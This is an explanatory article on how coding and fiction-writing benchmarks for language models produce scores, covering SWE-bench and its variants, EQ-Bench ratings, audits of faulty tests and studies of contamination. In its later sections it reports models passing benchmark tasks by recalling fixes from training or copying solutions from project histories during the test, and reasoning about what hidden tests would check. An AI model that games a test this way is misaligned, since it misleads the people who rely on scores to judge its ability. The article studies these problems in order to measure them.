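# Weaknesses of writing and coding benchmarks for language models, and what their rankings can show

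## How do writing and coding benchmarks produce a score?

A benchmark for language models is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers quote benchmark scores when they announce a new model, and customers and researchers use them to compare and choose models. A computer can check code by running it, so a coding benchmark can mark each task pass or fail. No comparable check exists for a short story, so a writing benchmark needs a reader. Because human readers are slow and expensive, the reader is often another language model.

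### From a bug report to a pass or a fail

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) builds a coding benchmark from work that programmers had already done. On GitHub, a site where programmers store and discuss code, users report bugs and request features in posts called issues. Another programmer may answer an issue with a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code. Good pull requests also include tests, small programs that run the code and check the result. Once the project's maintainers accept such a pull request, the site holds a problem, a solution and a way to check solutions.

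Jimenez and colleagues collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects. They kept those that maintainers had accepted, that resolved an issue and that changed the project's test files. Then they ran the tests before and after the human fix, and kept a task only if at least one test went from failing to passing. They also threw out tasks whose software would not install or run, which left 2,294 tasks.

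OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reproduces one of these tasks as an example of a good one. The task comes from SymPy, a Python library for algebra. A user had given the expression (2*x)/(x-1) to kernS, a function that reads algebra typed as text, and the program had crashed because the function tried to use a variable, kern, before it had a value. The issue contains little more than the error message and a few lines of code that reproduce the crash.

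The model under test receives the text of this issue and a copy of SymPy's code from before the repair. It does not receive the tests or the gold patch, which is the original human-written fix that the benchmark keeps as a reference solution. The model has to find the fault itself, and the codebases in SWE-bench average about 3,000 files and 438,000 lines, excluding test files. It returns a patch, a file that lists the lines to remove and the lines to add.

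A program then applies the patch and runs two groups of hidden tests. The fail-to-pass tests failed before the human repair and passed after it. In the SymPy task, the test calls kernS on the expression from the bug report and checks that the answer equals 2*x/(x-1). The pass-to-pass tests passed both before and after the human repair. These regression tests catch a patch that fixes one thing and breaks another. If a model's patch stops the crash but makes kernS misread another expression that a regression test covers, the task counts as unresolved even though the reported bug is gone.

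A patch must pass every test in both groups to resolve a task, and there is no partial credit. SWE-bench tasks have about nine fail-to-pass tests on average, and the median task has 51 more tests that check existing functions. The patch doesn't have to resemble the gold patch, since only the code's behaviour counts. The benchmark's score is the share of tasks that the model resolves, usually with one attempt at each.

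That percentage depends on the harness as well as the model. The harness is the software, including its prompts, tools and limits, that gives the model the issue, lets it look at files and collects its patch. In the first SWE-bench experiments, a keyword search picked out files that seemed relevant, and the model wrote its patch from those. Claude 2, the best model in the original comparison, resolved 1.96% of the tasks. Later harnesses let a model search the code, edit it, run it and try again over many turns. OpenAI noted that GPT-4's score on SWE-bench Lite, an easier selection of 300 tasks, ranged from 2.7% with an early harness to 28.3% with a better one.

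### SWE-bench, Verified and Pro

SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. In 2024 OpenAI, working with SWE-bench's creators, asked 93 Python developers to screen 1,699 randomly chosen tasks. Three developers rated each task from 0 to 3 on how unclear its description left the problem, and again on how far its fail-to-pass tests might reject valid solutions. OpenAI removed a task if any developer gave it a 2 or 3 on either question, or if it had another serious fault. From the remaining tasks, OpenAI took as many as possible of those that would need more than an hour of a developer's time, then chose the rest at random. SWE-bench Verified is scored in the same way as SWE-bench.

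For *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) at the company Scale AI assembled new, larger tasks rather than selecting again from the original SWE-bench. The gold patches average 107 lines across about four files, against 33 lines and fewer than two files in the original. The model also receives more information. Each problem statement, written in the style of an issue, comes with a list of requirements. If a task calls for new functions or classes, the model is also given the names that the tests expect, because a correct function under a different name would otherwise fail. Fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests again determine the result.

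SWE-Bench Pro has 1,865 tasks, of which 731 are public and 276 come from the private code of startups. Deng and colleagues hold back the other 858 to check later whether models have overfitted to the public ones. Reported scores normally refer to the public set.

| | SWE-bench | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro (public set) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Tasks | 2,294 | 500 | 731 |
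| Origin | 12 open-source projects | Subset of SWE-bench | 11 open-source projects |
| Languages | Python | Python | Python, Go, TypeScript, JavaScript |
| What the model receives | Issue and code | Issue and code | Rewritten issue, requirements, expected names where needed, and code |

As the best models came close to the top score on Verified, developers began to report scores on Pro instead, according to *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety's account of its own test runs.

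### From a story to a rating

EQ-Bench is a group of public leaderboards for emotional intelligence and writing, and Creative Writing v3 is its test of short fiction. The test has 32 prompts. According to *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), they cover areas such as humour, romance, spatial awareness and unusual points of view, and a Claude Sonnet model from Anthropic grades the responses. *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ?*, a Japanese guide that quotes the benchmark's documentation, explains that the previous version was saturated, meaning the grader could no longer tell the best models apart. The new prompts use difficult subjects to expose weaknesses, so that differences between strong models are easier to see.

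A made-up example of such a prompt is a request for a comic scene narrated by a parked car. The model writes three separate stories for each prompt, for a total of 96. The three stories will differ because the model's settings leave some randomness in its choice of words.

The grader first reads each story alone and marks it against a rubric, a list of criteria with a mark for each. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark on their own models, and they list narrative craft, character development, quality of prose and adherence to the prompt among the criteria. Such marking can be very detailed. An older version of *Judgemark*, EQ-Bench's companion test of how well models can grade fiction, had the grader apply 36 narrow criteria of good and bad writing, with a model answer for reference. The model's rubric score is the average of the marks for all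 its stories, including our parked-car stories.

The rubric score also gives the model a provisional rating relative to other models. The second stage, pairwise comparison, refines that rating. The grader sees two stories written to the same prompt, one by the new model and one by a model with a similar provisional rating, and decides which is better on each of nine criteria. Some criteria reward qualities such as coherence, originality and believable characters, while others penalise faults such as clichés, showy vocabulary and too many metaphors. The grader may not declare a draw, and it marks the size of each win with one to five plus signs.

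Before the comparison, the benchmark cuts both stories to 4,000 characters so that neither gains from length. The grader judges every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, and the benchmark averages the two results. If the parked-car story wins narrowly on originality and atmosphere but loses heavily on coherence, the benchmark counts the size of each win as well as the number of wins. A rating program uses the results to update the provisional ratings and arranges further matches until the ratings settle.

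### What a rating means

The arithmetic behind such ratings comes from competitive games. In the Bradley-Terry model, which Motwani and colleagues use for another fiction benchmark, every contestant has a strength s, a positive number, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength:

P(A beats B) = s_A / (s_A + s_B)

Given a long list of results, a program looks for the strengths that make those results most probable. It then converts each strength to a rating R on the scale that chess players know as Elo:

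R = 400 × log₁₀(s) + C

Here C is any constant one likes. Solving for the strengths and putting them back into the first formula gives the Elo formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

If A has a rating of 1600 and B has a rating of 1500, the exponent is −100/400, or −0.25. Ten to the power −0.25 is about 0.56, and 1/(1 + 0.56) is about 0.64, so A wins about 64% of its comparisons with B. A would win 50% if the ratings were equal and about 91% if it led by 400 points.

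The constant C cancels out of the final formula, which uses only the difference between the two ratings. Adding 1,000 to every rating on a leaderboard would give A 2600 and B 2500, and A would still win 64% of the time. Both leaderboards would fit any set of results equally well, so someone has to choose the scale's position. Motwani and colleagues set their untrained starting model at 1000. According to the Japanese guide, EQ-Bench sets DeepSeek-R1 at 1500 and the much weaker ministral-3b at 200, and fits the other models' ratings relative to those two.

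Fixing two models' ratings sets the size of a point as well as the position of the scale. EQ-Bench also uses Glicko, a rating system related to Elo that tracks the uncertainty in each rating, and modifies it to account for margins of victory. On that leaderboard, the 64% expected win rate for a 100-point lead is therefore best read as a rough guide.

A rating therefore has no absolute meaning. From a rating of 1500 alone, we can estimate how a model is likely to fare against others with known ratings, but not whether it writes well. If every model in the pool wrote dull stories, one of them would still come first. A model's rating can also depend on which other models are in the pool. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes another fiction benchmark, which used to report an average mark from 0 to 10 given by a panel of seven model graders. It now reports pairwise ratings that centre on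 zero and that a program recalculates whenever a model joins or leaves, so a model's rating can change even though its stories have not. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into one index, needs scores on a fixed scale, so it stopped updating its copy of the results at the last 0–10 leaderboard, from August 2025.

### Level, order, validity and reliability

A table of scores can show a level and an order. The level is the score itself, such as 80% of tasks resolved, and the order is which model scores above which. A pass rate gives both. A pairwise rating gives the order and the gaps between models, but its level has no meaning outside the pool of models compared.

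The overall level of models' scores can change independently of their ranking. The Center for AI Safety ran three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro in both Terminus-2, a harness that gives the model only a command line, and Codex, OpenAI's own harness.

| Model | Terminus-2 | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 50.5% | 54.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 38.3% | 50.7% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 37.4% | 52.1% |

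All three models score 4 to 15 points higher with Codex. The largest model ranks first in both columns, but mini and nano swap places. Out of 731 tasks, mini solves about seven more than nano in one column and about ten fewer in the other.

With gaps that small, a second run in the same harness might give a different order. The extent to which a measurement comes out the same when repeated is called its reliability. Chance affects both the answer a model writes and the verdict a model grader gives. The usual remedy is to repeat and average. EQ-Bench collects three stories for each prompt, and Motwani and colleagues, in their own head-to-head comparisons, had the grader judge every pair seven times.

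Construct validity is how well a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. SWE-bench is meant to measure how well a model fixes real software problems, and it scores the model by whether certain tests pass. EQ-Bench is meant to measure how well a model writes fiction, and its scores are based on the preferences of a model grader. Getting the same ranking each time a test is repeated does not establish validity, because a program that ranked stories by word count would also do this while measuring only length.

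Where the measurement depends on a grader, part of the evidence on both questions comes from asking a second grader and counting how often the two agree. The raw percentage flatters them, since two people tossing coins would agree half the time. The psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a correction in 1960, now known as Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed rate of agreement, and p_e is the rate expected by chance if each grader gave each grade as often as they actually did, but independently of the other grader. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, agreement at the chance rate gives 0, and agreement below that rate gives a negative value.

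Suppose two graders choose the better story in 100 pairs, each picks the first story half the time, and they agree on 80 pairs. Chance agreement is 0.5, so kappa is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.6. If they instead mark stories as acceptable or not, and each accepts 90% of them, they would agree on 82% of stories by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). An agreement rate of 80% would then give a kappa of about −0.11.

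Measured agreement on fiction falls between these two cases. Motwani and colleagues trained a model and had three people compare 500 pairs of stories, each with one story from the original model and one from the trained model. Any two readers agreed on the better story in 77% to 85% of pairs. The readers preferred the trained model about 70% of the time, which puts chance agreement near 58%. Fleiss' kappa, a version of the measure for more than two graders, was 0.55.

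## Do the tests in coding benchmarks mark code correctly?

In 2021 OpenAI published HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises with about eight tests each. One exercise asks for a function that takes two lists and returns the items they share, sorted and without repeats. ChatGPT's answer sorted the shared items but then put them into a Python set, which does not keep things in order. The numbers in the original tests happened to come out in the right order, so the program passed. Jiawei Liu and colleagues caught the mistake in 2023 with HumanEval+, which runs the same exercises against about 80 times as many tests. Given two copies of the list 6, 8, 1, the program returned 8, 1, 6 instead of 1, 6, 8.

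In that case the tests accepted incorrect code, which makes a model's score too high. Tests can also reject correct code, which makes the score too low. Both errors occur in the larger benchmarks that came after HumanEval, and the two errors have different causes.

A test can reject correct code by checking for something the task description leaves out, such as a particular function name or an extra feature. Sometimes the description and the test contradict each other. The same code can also pass a test on one operating system or version of Python and fail it on another. In the benchmark ProgramBench, a model rebuilds a program from its compiled version and its documentation. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 explains that the company left out 34 of the 200 tasks because the original program scored below 90% on the hidden tests.

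Wrong code passes when the tests don't check all the requested behaviour, or when a patch breaks something no test covers. SWE-bench Verified runs only the tests in the files that the original pull request's tests touched. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) cites research in which some models' patches passed those tests but broke other tests in the project's full suite. Project maintainers would also reject many of the patches that pass, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026).

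Much of the trouble comes from reusing tests that programmers wrote for another purpose. A programmer who fixes a bug writes tests to check that particular fix, for colleagues who may have discussed the problem at length. If the fix adds a function called get_annotation, the tests can call it by name, because no other fix has to pass them. SWE-bench and SWE-Bench Pro use the same tests to mark code from models that have seen neither the fix nor the discussion.

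### The faulty tasks in SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI had created SWE-bench Verified to screen out such tasks. In early 2026 it checked the benchmark again, because the best scores had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months and it wanted to know whether the models or the benchmark caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The reviewers found 59.4% of these tasks so faulty that even the most capable model or human would find them extremely difficult or impossible to solve.

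| Main fault | Share of the 138 audited tasks | Number of tasks | Share of all 500 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests insist on unstated details of the solution | 35.5% | 49 | 9.8% |
| Tests check features the description leaves out | 18.8% | 26 | 5.2% |
| Other | 5.1% | 7 | 1.4% |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 | 16.4% |

The tests for the task pylint-4551, for example, require an unstated detail. Pylint checks Python code, and it comes with pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a program's structure. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which give the types of values in Python code. For the code "a: str = None", the user wanted the diagram to show "a : String".

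The programmer who fixed this put part of the work into a new function, get_annotation. The project's tests import that function by name, but the name doesn't appear in the issue. If a model does the same work in a function called read_type_hint, Python can't find get_annotation when it loads the test file and stops with an error. None of the tests in that file run, so the patch fails even if every diagram is right.

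In sympy-18199, the tests check features that the description leaves out. The task concerns nthroot_mod(a, n, p), a SymPy function that looks for whole numbers x whose nth power leaves the same remainder as a when divided by p. If p divides a, x = 0 is always a solution, but a user had noticed that the function left it out. The user's example was nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17), which looks for numbers whose fifth power is divisible by 17.

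A model can fix the reported bug by adding a check for the case where p divides a. But the original pull request dealt with three issues at once, and it also made the function work when p is not prime. The hidden tests cover all three issues, while the task description comes from only one. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported bug correctly but failed the tests for the other two issues.

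Whether to blame the tests or the description for a task like this is partly a matter of taste. OpenAI first called such tests too wide, and later called the descriptions underspecified. Removing the extra tests would fix the SymPy task, and so would telling the model about the other two issues.

The 59.4% figure covers only tasks that o3 did not solve consistently. The 82 faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, but the true share could be higher because OpenAI did not audit the other 362. Since o3 solved those consistently, their tests can't be rejecting every correct solution. They may well be accepting wrong ones, though, and auditing only the tasks a model struggles with is a poor way to find such tests.

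Eight months earlier, Brand and Denain, writing for Epoch AI, had estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks were faulty. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the benchmark's leaderboard had solved, checked 40 of them by hand, and judged 14 of those (35%) invalid. At that rate, about 30 of the 85 would be faulty, or 6% of the benchmark. They got to 10% by assuming the same rate among tasks that only one or two of the submissions had solved.

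Brand and Denain meant this as an upper bound, so they counted doubtful cases as invalid. In one, the issue mentions a problem with negative hours, but the tests also check negative minutes. A programmer might reasonably be expected to think of both.

Both groups concentrated on hard tasks, so the gap between their estimates comes mostly from how often their reviewers found faults. If 35% of OpenAI's 138 tasks were faulty, that would be about 48 tasks, or just under 10% of the benchmark, which is the top of Epoch AI's range. OpenAI's engineers found faults in 59% of the 138. At least six people reviewed each task, so someone was more likely to notice a problem, and another team then had to confirm it. The higher estimate is therefore probably more accurate, though it still depends on what the reviewers thought a good programmer should work out unaided.

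### Lenient and mistaken tests in SWE-Bench Pro

Along with the February audit, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. OpenAI had found fewer signs that models had seen Pro's answers in training. Pro's lists of requirements and expected names also seemed to protect it against failures like the one in pylint.

The next day, an independent auditor published a check of 100 randomly chosen Pro tasks, done with help from Claude, and warned people not to switch. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient. In one task, the model has to change NodeBB, a program for running web forums, so that people can register with an invitation but no email address. Both relevant tests supply an email address, so a patch that still requires one could pass.

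The auditor guessed that the benchmark included any change that edited a project's tests, even if the edit checked nothing new. In the NodeBB task, the programmer had only adjusted existing tests to suit a new way of calling the code. The old code fails the adjusted tests because it doesn't support the new calls, and the new code passes them, so they count as fail-to-pass tests even though they never check the rule about email addresses.

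Pro's lists of requirements often went far beyond what the tests check, and included untested details of the original programmer's solution. A model that met these extra requirements would get no more credit than one that ignored them.

A task from flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, has tests that only code with a bug can pass. Flipt's isnotoneof operator should return true when a value is missing from a list, but the original programmer made it behave like its opposite, isoneof. The project later fixed the mistake, but the benchmark uses tests from before the fix. One of them checks the value 3 against the list 5, 3.14159, 4. The correct answer is true, since 3 is not in the list, but the test accepts only false.

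OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) reports an audit of Pro. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken, meaning that a pass or a failure might be weak evidence of a model's ability. OpenAI then reviewed those 286 in two ways.

In one review, AI agents explored each project's code, ran tests and studied how models had failed. They needed access to the code because a programmer can often work out what a vague description means from how the rest of the project does things, so a vague description can still be fair. After several rounds of investigation by the agents, a researcher read their summaries and made the final decision. The review classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the public set.

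In the other review, five experienced engineers examined each task. They formed a view from the description, the tests and the gold patch before looking at the automatic analysis. They judged 249 tasks (34.1%) to be broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

Both reviews sorted the faults into four main kinds: tests that are too strict, descriptions that leave out requirements, tests that check too little, and descriptions that mislead. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* gives an example of a misleading description from the OpenLibrary project. The description specifies a single space in a piece of text, but the hidden test requires two, so a model that follows the instructions fails.

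The engineers and the agents differed most over lenient tests. For 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers' most common label was lenient tests, compared with 4.1% for the agents. Even the engineers' figure may be too low, because they saw only tasks that the filter had flagged. The filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, and a wrong patch that passes a lenient test isn't recorded as a failure. This may be why the auditor who picked tasks at random found lenient tests so prominent.

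OpenAI also had something to gain from discrediting the benchmark. In figures that R&D World (2026) compiled from the companies' publications, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 58.6% on Pro and Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 80.3%. But the independent auditor had judged Pro more harshly than OpenAI later did, and had done so in February, while OpenAI was still recommending it. Anyone can also check the public tasks.

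### How models pass broken tasks

According to Scale Labs, GPT-5 was the best model at Pro's launch and solved 23.3% of the public tasks. The top score reached 80.3% within eight months. If 30% of the tasks were impossible, no model could score above 70%.

Lenient tests partly explain this, because they make a task easier. For about 69 of the 249 tasks that the engineers judged broken, the most common label was lenient tests. The faults in the other 180 or so mostly make the task harder to pass. The engineers did not judge the remaining 482 tasks broken. A model that solved all 482 and passed all 69 lenient tasks, but failed the rest, would score 75.4%.

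A score of 80.3% means passing about 587 tasks, so even this model would also need to pass 36 of the 180, or a fifth. If it solved only 90% of the 482 sound tasks, it would need to pass 84 of the 180, or nearly half.

Models must therefore be passing many tasks whose tests are unfair. They can do this because a test that is too strict still passes any solution close enough to the original. In the pylint task, a model might happen to choose the name get_annotation, a natural name for a function that reads annotations. A model may also remember the original fix from its training, or find it in the project's history while working on the task. OpenAI began to suspect that models were remembering fixes when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that the company had considered almost impossible.

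The figures for SWE-bench Verified are even harder to explain by skill alone. Anthropic reported in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had scored 96.0%, which is about 480 of the 500 tasks. It must have passed at least 62 of the 82 tasks that OpenAI's engineers had faulted, even if all 20 of its failures were among them. Either the engineers were too quick to call a task unsolvable, or the model got the missing details from somewhere other than the description, and both are probably true to some extent.

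When scores are this high, a few dozen faulty tasks can account for a lot of apparent progress. The rise from 74.9% to 80.9% that prompted OpenAI's audit amounts to 30 tasks. Models could have gained all 30 by guessing or remembering more of what unfair tests require, without getting any better at fixing software.

Scores on Pro have also continued to rise. By November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 89.9%, or about 657 tasks, according to a collection of developers' own figures cited in Morph's *SWE-bench Pro Leaderboard* (2026). By the engineers' count, a model with that score must have passed at least 106 of the 180 tasks whose faults make them harder to pass. Scale AI, which made the benchmark, publishes a separate leaderboard for which it runs every model in the same harness. The best score there was 61.5%, by Muse Spark 1.1. The two scores come from different models and different harnesses,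 so the gap can't be attributed to either difference alone.

### What developers use instead

OpenAI called for new benchmarks that experienced software developers would write specifically for testing models, but it did not name a replacement for Pro. The Decoder reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks models, had already dropped Pro from its coding index in June 2026 because some models were copying solutions from the projects' histories. The firm switched to DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 tasks that its makers wrote from scratch.

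Companies' launch announcements have also moved on to other benchmarks. In *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*, Franzen (2026) highlights the September launch's coding results on Terminal-Bench 4.0, FrontierCode 1.1 and CursorBench 4.0. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026), published six days later, reports 70.6% on Terminal-Bench 4.0 as its coding result, up from 10.3% for the previous Sonnet.

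Terminal-Bench 4.0 avoids unstated requirements by describing the task in great detail, at least in the example that Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) quotes. The model has to build a faster version of part of NetworkX, a Python library for analysing networks. The instructions list the features that it can leave out, describe the cases in which hidden tests will compare its answers with those of the original library, and state that the new version must be at least 5,000 times as fast. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, objects that models are already very good at following long, careful instructions, while users increasingly want them to work autonomously.

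Senior SWE-bench, from the data company Snorkel AI, keeps its feature requests vague and adapts its tests to each solution. According to Snorkel AI's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), an AI agent looks at each model's solution and writes tests for it, following a recipe designed by experts. If a solution calls its function read_type_hint, the agent can presumably write tests that use that name. However, the agent may write bad tests, and it may write better tests for one model's solution than for another's. Claude Fable 5 had the best score in July 2026, at 29.1%.

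To mark code more accurately in FrontierCode 2.0, released in October 2026, Cognition had more than 20 open-source developers build tasks from projects they maintain. Each developer spent over 40 hours per task. They also wrote the grading criteria, which cover the code's design as well as its behaviour. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion the developers marked as essential. Claude Opus 5.5 had the top score at launch, 45.5%.

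While checking the tasks, Cognition often found subtle faults in the fixes that the projects had accepted. In 80% of the tasks, the reference solution now differs from the original pull request. In one case, an AI agent found a security hole in the accepted code, and Cognition reported it to the project. Using accepted fixes as gold patches, as SWE-bench does, means assuming that a fix good enough for the maintainers is good enough to define the right answer. Cognition's findings suggest that this assumption is often wrong, at least by Cognition's demanding standard.

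FrontierCode 2.0 also marks models on requirements that the instructions leave out, which OpenAI had treated as a fault in Pro. Cognition argues that a model can be expected to infer them from the instructions and the existing code. For example, if a user reports a bug in one part of a program and the same bug exists in a similar part, a thorough programmer fixes both. Expecting that is fairer than expecting a particular function name, as the pylint task did, because a programmer could understand the whole project and still choose another name. Many cases will fall between these two, and FrontierCode relies on the maintainers' judgement to settle them.

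Model graders can still penalise good code. On the earlier FrontierCode 1.1, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5 scored lower at its highest effort settings than at medium effort. At higher effort, Opus 5 made more unrequested improvements, and the model grader took off marks for them because it is meant to reward changes that a maintainer could merge as they stand. Anthropic had an interest in making its model look good, but it reported the official score and tested its explanation by adding a brief instruction to stay within the scope of the task. With that instruction, the model recovered its performance on most of the affected tasks.

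## How much of a coding score comes from having seen the answer?

The fixes behind SWE-bench and most of SWE-Bench Pro are public, so a model may have a task's answer without working it out. This is called contamination if the fix was in the model's training data, and answer retrieval if the model finds the fix while taking the test. Testers can look for retrieval in the record of what the model did, and they can prevent it by putting the fix out of reach, but they can't do either with a fix the model learned in training.

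A model can learn a fix without seeing the benchmark. Developers train models on recent copies of popular open-source projects, and once a project accepts a fix, later copies of its code usually contain it. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined six bug-fixing benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified. More than 85% of the projects they draw on appear in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models, and more than half of the fixes were still in the projects' code.

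### What models can recite

The most direct sign of contamination is a model that can recite the answer. As part of its February 2026 audit of Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. GPT-5 received the task's ID, description, gold patch and tests. It then had 15 turns to draw out what the other model knew, and could change its approach after each reply. A model grader judged how much new information about the task each reply revealed. When the evidence looked strong, a second grader checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in its questions.

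All three models recited some material from memory. Gemini 3 Flash was given only the ID of a Django task, which corrects a rule that let usernames end in an invisible line break. It reproduced details of the description and the gold patch, including line numbers. GPT-5.2 was given part of a sentence about a missing username and wrote the condition that the real fix had added, which also covers a missing password.

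The Claude example is weaker evidence that the model had seen the answer than OpenAI suggests. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and function in Astropy, an astronomy library, and quoted a comment there word for word. But the fix deleted that comment and the code below it, so both were in Astropy before the fix. Claude had clearly learned the project's code, though it could have done so without seeing the fix.

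A model that can recite material from a task has seen it before, but might have solved the task anyway. The Django username fix, for example, only replaces one symbol with another in two places, so a model that can recite it could very likely work it out too. OpenAI also published examples rather than a count of the tasks its three models could recite. We therefore can't use its probe to calculate how many points contamination added to any model's score.

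In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted how many of the tasks in Verified each model could recall. Human experts showed each model a task's description piece by piece and checked its replies for details they had not yet revealed. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled specific contents of the patch or the tests on more than 18%.

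The lower figure is safer, because the higher one includes cases where a model only named the right file or function. Anyone who knows Django well can often guess where a bug is. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites an earlier study by Liang and colleagues, in which models gave the right file path up to 76% of the time on Verified, but also up to 53% outside it.

Researchers can also compare a model's patches with the gold patches, since a model reciting from memory would often produce nearly identical code. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces another coding benchmark built on open-source projects, made this comparison and did not find many near-identical patches. This rules out wholesale copying from memory, but a model could still remember how a bug was fixed and write the code in its own way.

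### Passing a task that should be nearly impossible

GPT-5.2's success on OpenAI's 31 nearly impossible tasks is better evidence that memory affects scores. In one Django task, the hidden tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the task description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning mentioned an edit_only parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2". It added the parameter, reasoning that the hidden tests would check new behaviour. OpenAI traced this knowledge to Django's release notes.

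Here the model used information from its training data to pass a test that it would otherwise probably have failed. Such contamination is hard to avoid, because a developer could remove every copy of SWE-bench and of the fix from its training data and still leave in the release notes.

The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of the benchmark, but memory could have added more or less than 6.2 points to GPT-5.2's score. GPT-5.2 may have passed some of these tasks by guessing, and OpenAI may have been wrong to think others nearly impossible. Memory could also have helped with ordinary tasks, where a pass wouldn't look suspicious. And since remembered details help a model pass unfair tests, memory probably raises scores more on Verified than it would on a benchmark with sound tests.

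### Estimating the inflation

If a model does much worse on tasks published after its training ended, memory probably helped it on the older ones. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) tests for this by collecting dated problems from programming contests and continually adding new ones, so testers can compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training cutoff. The paper reported signs of contamination, and also signs that some models had overfitted to HumanEval, an older set of short exercises.

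The comparison works only if the new tasks are about as hard as the old ones, which is difficult to arrange with real software repairs. Chen and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 mini on Verified and on 110 tasks from SWE-rebench, a benchmark that keeps collecting new GitHub issues. All 110 were newer than the model, which solved 17.3% of them and 46.8% of Verified. The gap of nearly 30 points can't be attributed to contamination alone, because OpenAI had screened Verified for clear descriptions and fair tests, and the new tasks may be harder.

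To get around this problem, Chen and colleagues disguised the old tasks by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, reordering the code and rewriting the parts near the fix, all without changing what the programs did. Django's QuerySet, for example, might become LedgerSuite. A translation program converted the model's commands and its patch back to the original names, so the original hidden tests still applied.

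| Model | Verified | Verified, disguised | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% | 8.4 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 46.8% | 35.6% | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 6.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (300 tasks) | 56.7% | 42.3% | 14.4 |

The Gemini model was tested on only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall, so its score probably fell more than it would have on the full benchmark. For the other three models, renaming alone lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the issue made little difference. In one Django task, a model needed 37 actions to fix the original code and 217 to fix the disguised code, though it produced the same patch.

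Misleading names would slow down any programmer, even one who had never seen the project. To check for this effect, Chen and colleagues also disguised the 110 new tasks, and GPT-5.4 mini still solved 17.3%. This result is reassuring, but it rests on only 19 solved tasks. If the disguise had reduced the model's successes by the same proportion as on Verified, it would have solved four or five fewer tasks, and random variation could hide a drop that small.

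The disguise also removes the benefit of general familiarity with well-known projects, which is a legitimate advantage. A programmer who has worked on Django for years fixes its bugs faster than a newcomer. Some of the 6 to 11 points must come from this familiarity rather than from remembered answers. But a model might recognise a disguised bug and still remember how to fix it, so the figures aren't a strict upper limit on the effect of remembered answers.

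Wu and colleagues instead removed the tasks that a model had probably seen. They first tested whether the model could complete distinctive snippets from a project, which would suggest that the project was in its training data. Then they checked whether each task's fix was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. For most of the ten best submissions on the Verified leaderboard in October 2025, this left 174 of the 500 tasks.

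The ten submissions scored 5% to 12% lower on those tasks, in relative terms. The best one fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, and the tenth from 70.4% to 62.1%. Part of the drop occurs because the remaining tasks are harder on average. Tasks that would take a programmer one to four hours make up 14% of them, compared with 8% of the full benchmark. Adjusting for the mix of difficulties reduces the best submission's drop from 4.1 points to about 1.6, and the tenth's from 8.3 to about 5.3.

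These figures could also be too low. Wu and colleagues count a task as clean if later versions of the project no longer contain the fix, but a model may still have been trained on a discussion of the fix or, like GPT-5.2, on release notes that describe it. Together, the two studies suggest that familiarity adds between 2 and 11 points to a score on Verified, and that the amount varies a lot between models.

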